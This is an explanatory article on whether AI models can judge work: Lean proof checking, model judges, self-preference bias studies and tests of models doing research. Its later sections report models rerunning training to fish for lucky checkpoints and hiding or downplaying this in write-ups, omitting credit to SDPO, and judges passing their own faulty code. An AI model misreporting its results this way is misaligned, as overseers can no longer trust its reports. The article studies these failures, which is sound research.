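# Can AI Models Judge Their Own Work, and Do Their Formal Proofs Match the Written Ones?

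## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves to judgement

Scientists, programmers and mathematicians have long relied on other experts to find mistakes in new work. AI systems now write papers, programs and proofs faster than experts can read them, and two substitutes for expert review have become common. One is to ask an AI model to judge the work, sometimes the same model that produced it. The other, available mainly in mathematics and parts of software engineering, is to have a computer check a formal proof step by step.

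The shortage of readers is clearest in mathematics. New mathematics papers on arXiv, a server for work not yet peer reviewed, rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August (Craven, *Where will all the papers go?*, 2026), and the supply of qualified referees did not grow with them. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026), which nobody is going to read from end to end.

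Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. arXiv threatens to suspend authors for a year if they post unchecked model output, according to CERN Courier (2026).

### A proof that a computer can check

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper written that way. Ordinary proofs are written in prose and leave the reader to fill in the steps the author finds obvious.

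Lean makes something close to Hilbert's definition usable. Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2014, according to an introduction by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin. Most users build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. Here is a small theorem, lightly adapted from Lean's own textbook, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

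```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨i, hi⟩, ⟨j, hj⟩ => ⟨i + j, by rw [hi, hj, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there exists a k with n = 2k. The theorem's statement runs from the word `theorem` to the `:=` at the end of the next line. It states that if natural numbers m and n are both even, then m + n is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` refer to the assumptions that m and n are even. Everything after that `:=` is the proof. It uses the assumptions to obtain numbers i and j with m = 2i and n = 2j, then takes i + j as the k for m + n. The equation m + n = 2(i + j) follows by substitution and the distributive law, which is named `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library.

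The definition of "even" is part of the theorem's statement, although it is on a separate line. If `2 * k` were changed to `k`, every number would count as even. The theorem would keep its name and an easy proof would still pass the checker, but the result would be worthless.

The instruction `by rw [...]` is a tactic, a small program that works out tedious steps. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them. A tactic must ultimately produce a complete proof in Lean's logic, which a separate program, the kernel, checks. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a chapter of a university course, builds a miniature prover this way, and its entire trusted checker is 234 lines long. Lean's real kernel is longer, but still tiny compared with the code that searches for proofs. This arrangement suits language models, which are good at proposing plausible proofs. As *From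 Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, nobody needs to trust a proposal, because the kernel will reject it if it is wrong.

An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean then prints a warning but accepts the statement as though it were proved. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), one user "proves" 1 = 2 with `sorry` and derives 3 = 4 from it. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing everything a theorem assumes without proof. Any entry in that list needs an explanation unless it is one of the three axioms that are normal according to Lean's reference manual: `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any nonempty type) and `Quot.sound` (one can treat equivalent objects as equal).

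The same user gives an example that the list of axioms does not catch. A theorem takes 1 = 2 as a hypothesis and concludes 3 = 4. The proof is complete and the list is empty, because the author openly included the false assumption in the theorem's statement. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses can never all hold, so it is true but never applies.

In 1979, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process of reading and criticism. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise*, and they question whether the kernel itself can be trusted, citing bugs that people and AI agents found in Lean during the summer of 2026. Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and so did Nanoda, an independently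 written checker. This is a serious objection, because anything can be proved from one accepted falsehood. But their claim that a reader must also trust the language model's chain of reasoning goes too far, because the kernel makes that trust unnecessary.

Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as potentially malicious ones, and Lean's manual recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes down the statement to be proved. The tool then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms and, in the strictest setting, that several separately written kernels accept it. A bug shared by all the kernels would still go undetected. Each additional independent kernel reduces that risk, but not the risk that the statement itself is the wrong one.

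### From the headline claim to the kernel

Most people never see the Lean code. They see a headline claim, for instance that a model has settled a famous problem. That claim rests on a theorem in ordinary mathematical language, called the informal statement. The informal statement rests in turn on a formal statement in Lean, a formal proof of that statement, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof. A formal statement together with a proof that a kernel accepts is called a formal certificate.

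Suppose a company announces that its model has worked out how evenness behaves under addition, publishes a paper with the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, and attaches the code above. The announcement is broader than the paper's theorem, since a full account would also cover odd numbers. The paper's theorem is also broader than the one in the code. Most readers count −4 as an even number, but Lean's type `Nat` contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the formal theorem doesn't cover negative numbers. The kernel doesn't detect either gap, because it checks only whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement.

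| Step | What has to hold | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim to informal statement | The theorem in the paper amounts to what the announcement promises | A reader who knows the subject |
| Informal statement to formal statement | The Lean statement, with all its definitions, says what the written theorem says | A reader who knows the subject and Lean |
| Formal statement to formal proof | The proof establishes exactly that statement, with no gaps and no extra axioms | The kernel, together with the list of axioms |

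Lean can compile a false statement. Xena shows a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement because it is well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof of it.

The amount a reader has to judge varies widely. For even numbers, it is one line of definitions. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

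DeMillo and Lipton count this dependence on definitions among the fatal flaws of machine-checked proof. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula gives 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler did not have the concepts to exclude such solids, and mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excludes them. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a kernel would not have helped find that definition. But the problem arose in ordinary written mathematics, and Lean at least forces an author to write each definition down where others can inspect it.

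### Faithful to the statement, faithful to the argument

A translation into Lean has statement faithfulness if the formal statement says what the informal statement says. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a faithful statement and a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. A translation also has proof faithfulness if the formal proof follows the argument of the written proof, but the kernel doesn't check this. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a proof that follows the author's reasoning.

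Beginners proving that the sum of two even numbers is even often write "let m = 2k and n = 2k, so m + n = 4k, which is even." Using k twice covers only the case where m and n are equal. If somebody asks a model to turn this argument into Lean, the model may return the correct proof above, with its separate i and j. The kernel will accept that proof even though the student's argument is still wrong.

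In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding some Lean proof of a given statement from translating a text so that its definitions, lemmas and arguments all keep their meaning. They found that OpenAI's Lean code for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow departs from the written argument in several places.

A faithful translation of the student's text would have got stuck at the second k, which would have been useful. *FaithformBench* (2026) applies this idea to single steps of reasoning, requiring that a valid step become a true formal statement and an invalid step a false one. A referee therefore needs proof faithfulness to decide whether the written argument works, and a student needs it to learn from the formal version. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-verified proof conveys "a single bit" of information,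 verified or not. Their complaint is fair when nobody can connect the certificate to a readable argument, but much less fair when each formal step corresponds to a sentence in the written proof. Mao and colleagues add that the two proofs cannot fully agree, because a written proof leaves out steps that a Lean proof has to supply.

### Asking a model for its verdict

A proof kernel cannot check most work, because claims such as "this experiment was worth running" have no formal statement. People instead give such work to a model judge, which is a language model instructed to assess it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) is an early example of the practice.

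The judge can score a single item or compare two and pick the better one. For scoring, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step analysis followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Sometimes the judge also gets a reference answer, which helps where its own knowledge is unreliable. Comparison is easier because the judge needs no stable scale, but the winner may still be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that scoring one solution to a mathematics problem puts more weight on logical validity, missing steps and partial credit.

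A model might be able to judge work that it could not do well itself, because checking is often easier than producing. Solving an equation may take several steps, while testing a proposed solution takes one substitution. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate this computational advantage from two others: recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and recognising good prose is easier than writing it. They taught small open models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer on request but confirmed both the old and the new one as true, so models are not always more reliable at the easier task.

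*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. Each model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right in its solutions. This is encouraging, but the bar is low, because a judge that approved every step would be accurate on exactly the share of steps that were right. The result means that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

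The advantage disappears when checking amounts to solving the problem again. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. They accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Hiding the proposed answer and asking for a fresh solution helped little, because when the first answer was wrong, the model made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Medical images are a hard case, and larger models working on text may do better. But any model that misreads something while working can misread it again while judging, and then its approval is no evidence that the answer is right.

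Judging can also become harder as the models that produce the work improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that a judge spots easily, while stronger models make errors that are harder to catch.

What the judge is asked also matters a great deal. Whether a piece of work is correct is a matter of fact, and in mathematics a kernel can sometimes settle it. Whether the work is good (original, useful, worth reading) is hard to measure objectively, so researchers usually have to test the judge against the opinions of experts, who disagree among themselves. Whether the work matches its description is a third question. To answer it, the judge compares two things, such as a Lean statement with a theorem or an abstract with the results of an experiment, and it can do that well without knowing whether either is true.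 The theorem about even numbers is correct but of no interest to research, and the company misdescribed it by announcing it as an account of how evenness behaves under addition.

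## Whether models favour their own output over better work by others

A model judge has self-preference bias if it rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. This bias would distort the many rankings of AI models that rely on model judges. It could also harm training. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a model trained on its own verdicts may come to satisfy its own preferences without getting better at the task.

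Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to the problem in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. When judging summaries of news articles, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Much of the work since then has been on how to measure this bias. Better controls have removed much of the bias reported in earlier experiments, and it is often unclear whether the rest is related to authorship.

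### Why the raw win rate misleads

The simplest measure is a win rate. A researcher shows the judge many pairs of answers, one its own and one by another model, and counts how often it picks its own. Suppose a judge does so in 60 of 100 pairs. That is a bias of 10 points only if each model wrote the better answer in half the pairs. If the judge's own answer is better in 52 pairs, the bias is 8 points. If it is better in 70, the judge underrates its own work.

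Here is one way the 60 picks could come about:

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| The other answer is better | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 8 points are the difference between two kinds of mistake: 13 wins that the judge's answers did not deserve, minus 5 deserved wins that it failed to award. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this as

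bias = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − d)

where a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better (0.52), u is the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is worse (13/48, or 27%), and d is the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is better (47/52, or 90%). A judge that made 20 mistakes of each kind would have a bias of zero and still be a bad judge. Anyone worried about a model approving its own faulty work should therefore look at u.

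### Gold judgments

Computing the 8 points requires knowing which answer is really better. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a "gold judgment". The paper's DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate for the same answers. This is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the bonus the judge gives its own answers, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability.

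They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 examples each of general requests, German–English translation and questions that invite false answers. The correction changed the conclusion for Qwen2.5-72B, which slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of pairs, while the gold judges preferred them in 54.5%. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have appeared to show mild self-preference, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of pairs.

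The gold judgments are only a proxy. On 100 requests, human annotators gave the stronger of two models 63% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66%, but the annotators and gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

Small models had by far the highest scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But the formula assumes that the judge can detect the true difference in quality and then adds a bonus to its own answer, and a very small model may not detect any difference. A model that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without favouring itself.

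### Tasks with an answer key

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks that a program can mark, so they did not need gold judges. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. To measure bias, the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

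They computed two rates. The legitimate rate is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer that were correct. The harmful rate, u in the formula above, is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right.

When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. On the mathematics problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were correct. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three sets. But when Qwen2.5-72B had made a mistake, it preferred its own wrong answer to a right one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers more often.

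Those percentages come from small samples, because a strong model makes few mistakes. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment, they had only 20 problems of this kind for Qwen2.5-72B, and the model voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54%. They averaged probabilities, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had counted verdicts, which may explain part of the gap.

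### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A high harmful rate still doesn't establish that the judge favours itself. The problems a model gets wrong are the ones it finds hard, and it will probably judge anybody's answers to them badly. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues took each case in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, keeping the better answer the same. Any votes the judge still gave to the losing answer could not come from favouring its own work.

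Suppose the judge in the invented example also picks the substitute in 11 of the 48 pairs. Then only 2 of its 13 undeserved wins are left for self-preference to explain, so the bias is 2/48, or about 4 percentage points.

Across reruns of four earlier studies, votes that the judge also gave to the substitutes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias. About half the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. Qwen2.5-0.5B had picked its own inferior answers to general requests 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance and 0.2 points less often than it picked the substitutes. On news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries about 18 points less often than it picked other models' inferior ones.

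Some bias survived, though, and it was mostly in the stronger judges. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on the multiple-choice questions:

| Parameters of the judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
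| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

This reverses the trend in *Beyond the Surface*, probably because the DBG score counts every undeserved win, and small models get many of those through incompetence. Once the control accounts for incompetence, the larger Qwen models have the larger excess. On the mathematics problems, however, none of the Llama judges showed any excess.

Even the excess may have little to do with authorship. The substitute answer is also wrong, but usually in a different way. Suppose the right answer is A, but the judge arrives at B both when answering the question and when judging. It will prefer its own B to A, but it has no reason to prefer a substitute answer C to A. It would therefore show a large excess even if it could not tell which answer was its own. A stricter control would use another model's answer with the same mistake. For somebody relying on the verdict,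 it makes no difference whether a model approves its own error out of favouritism or because it makes the same mistake again when judging.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared only answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their scores were 9.25 and 9.375.

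Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted how often it picked its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge picked an answer designated in advance both times when comparing two equally good answers by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself.

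Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed little bias either way. But seven of the 20 were poor judges, picking the clearly better answer in fewer than 80% of easy comparisons. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points and three fell in between. Some models that wrote good answers still judged others' answers unfairly.

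This design has two problems. First, some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for "equal". Human experts who sorted a deliberately difficult sample agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time. Second, the baseline corrects for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but not fully for general preferences for a certain style. Yang and colleagues argue that it cancels these out too, but a judge that favours long answers and also writes them will pick its own more often than the baseline, and would do the same if someone else had written them.

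### Yes-or-no criteria

Many evaluations now avoid overall verdicts and give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or does not. One might expect this to leave less room for bias. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models that served both as authors and as judges. For criteria that a program can check they used IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was whether the code passes a particular test. Their measure is a ratio:

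(rate at which the judge passes its own failures) / (rate at which it passes the failures of unrelated models)

A value of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as those about commas, most judges were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On the programming tests, GPT-5's value was 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed (128 of 337), while the average for unrelated models was 1.9%.

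GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own programs passed 94% of the tests, so its rare failures may have been unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

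HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has criteria that call for judgement, and the reference here was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. The two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own failures than with other models' failures.

Bias therefore seems to depend on the task as much as on the model. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 on the medical conversations and 1.34 on code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked itself down heavily in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, had a ratio of 1.78 on code. These results are compatible. Choosing between two equally good pieces of advice is mostly a matter of taste, and a model may not like its own style best. Whether a program is faulty is a matter of fact, and a model that made an error when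 writing the program may make the same error when judging it.

### Accepting corrections

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts, which would hinder any system that has a model revise its own work. They took 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, each of which broke an IFEval instruction, and paired each draft with an edit that fixed the fault. A program confirmed both the fault and the fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, while a model from another family decided on the same edit in a new one.

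Authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits and outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no sign that authors defend their drafts. In 38 of their 39 rejections, authors cited a supposed flaw in the edit, such as breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other, the author said in effect that it preferred the original.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. Outsiders rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while every group of authors rejected close to 15%. An unusually strict outsider could therefore hide an author's reluctance to accept edits. The task was also easy, because the editor did not have to find the mistake, and there is little to disagree about once someone has pointed out that a required word is missing. The result fits well with the rubric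 experiment, where most judges had a ratio close to 1 on the same kind of instructions.

The judges in all these experiments are older than the strongest current models, which may behave differently.

### What might cause the bias

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess which outputs were their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. On the simple instructions, the two figures were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart. The result for code fits the theory, but it is only a correlation. A program typical of a model is easy for that model to recognise, and it may also contain the model's typical mistakes.

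GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, provides some evidence against the theory that judges favour work because they recognise it as their own. Its ratio was 6.0 for its own failed programs and 9.0 for those of GPT-5, another OpenAI model. If self-recognition caused the leniency, GPT-oss-120B should not have been more lenient with GPT-5's programs than with its own. Similar training, and therefore similar mistakes, would explain the result more easily, and so would the greater difficulty of finding GPT-5's mistakes.

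A second possible explanation for the bias is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and its own output tends to get a high one. Perplexity falls as that probability rises, so low perplexity means a familiar text. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the bias should disappear when a judge compares equally familiar texts. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on code, but only 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a proper test.

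To study familiarity, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that style matters, but a rewrite by a stronger model may also bring the two answers closer in quality, which would lower the score even of a judge that was only guessing. They also found that each of two Llama models gave more attention (the weight a network places on each part of its input) to its own answers than the other model did, but this doesn't show that the attention causes the preference.

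The third possible cause is shared error, where a model judges its work wrongly because of the same misunderstanding that led to the mistake, as happened with the medical-image models of Jin and colleagues. Shared error would account for the strong effect on code and the weak one on commas. It would also account for the larger excess self-preference of strong models on multiple-choice questions, since a strong model is more consistent and will more often arrive at the same wrong answer twice. It would not explain why a judge prefers one of two equally good ways to clean a showerhead, and style is a more natural explanation there. No experiment here separates the causes cleanly, but shared error seems the most likely of the three for technical work.

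### What reduces it

Asking the judge to reason before it gives a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially lowered the rate at which models preferred their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. With the swap control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models became more biased. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. These findings can both hold, because reasoning makes a judge more accurate, so it approves fewer wrong answers, including its own. That does not necessarily narrow the gap between how it treats its own mistakes and those of others.

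Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, and that of the other three by less than a fifth on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning two models on the same set of conversations also reduced the bias, but their paper gives conflicting starting values, so the size of the effect is unclear.

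Using several judges works better, at least for code. When Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on each test, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Voting made no significant difference on the simple instructions, where there was little bias initially.

A ratio of 4.2 is still high. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so other judges must have passed many of the same faulty programs. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 models had failed, where any "pass" is a mistake, and found that the five judges tended to make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Using a judge from another family removes any favouritism a model has towards its own work, but not the errors that both models share.

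## How well models judge quality in research and technical work

Research rarely has known correct answers to check against, unlike the mathematics and coding problems in the self-preference experiments. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was worth running, which results belong in the abstract and whether a chart shows what it is meant to show. Research taste is the ability to tell which questions, ideas and findings are worth pursuing or reporting.

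Researchers can test how well a model judges quality by asking it to assess finished work, or by giving it a project and observing what it chooses to do. The second method is closer to real research but harder to interpret, because a poor paper may come from poor judgement or from having no better idea.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its employees' regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of new research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. The models got one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, trace the idea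 for the test to a colleague, Anson Ho, who tried in February to hand his job to AI and found that it failed every task.

Epoch graded the results against the rubric it would apply to an employee, where 100% means the task can safely be given to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. They may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have passed the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

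In one pilot experiment, Astra was evaluating other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It counted these failures correctly but presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own mistake had caused them. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

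The 65% figure makes performance on the whole job look slightly worse than it is. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

Newer models did better, though not uniformly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the work tasks evidently measure something the benchmarks miss. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

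Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is the most worrying error for anyone who lets a model decide when its work is finished. The cause may be poor judgement rather than favouritism, because a model that can't tell why a clean chart is better than a cluttered one will choose the cluttered one no matter who made it. The swap control that Roytburg and colleagues used could separate the two explanations.

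### Reinventing a training method

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether a model can carry a research project from first idea to final result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares models with the human inventors of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access, and was told to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline.

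On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Owen (2026), in the longer report of the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, so a lucky run could look like an improvement. If a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, although the method is no better. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements,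 and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the older methods behind them.

Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. But the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Their reporting was unsound even though they judged this point correctly, so better taste alone would not have made the write-ups trustworthy.

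Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully solved the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Taste also includes knowing when to persist with a good idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results.

### When the original authors do the grading

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no number to improve, unlike the tasks in InnovationEval. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other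 was about how to detect that the data in a table have shifted away from the kind of data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credits for experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without trouble, and their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the original authors' early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to what the agents did next. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then argued that no detector of the intended type could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

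Each time one of the two agents finished a draft, a subagent reviewed it, seeing only the paper and a conference review form. Both agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that human reviewers found later. For example, a human reviewer complained that the main traits in the personas paper "appear hand-picked", and the agent's own reviewer had already called them "hand-picked".

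But the AI reviews listed such fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. They also trusted the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, too much after it recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own.

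Kirgis and colleagues think their results suggest that models are better at reviewing research than at doing it, but they admit that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. Running the same reviewer on the human authors' papers would have been an easy way to check. The AI verdicts were also too mild, mostly "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright.

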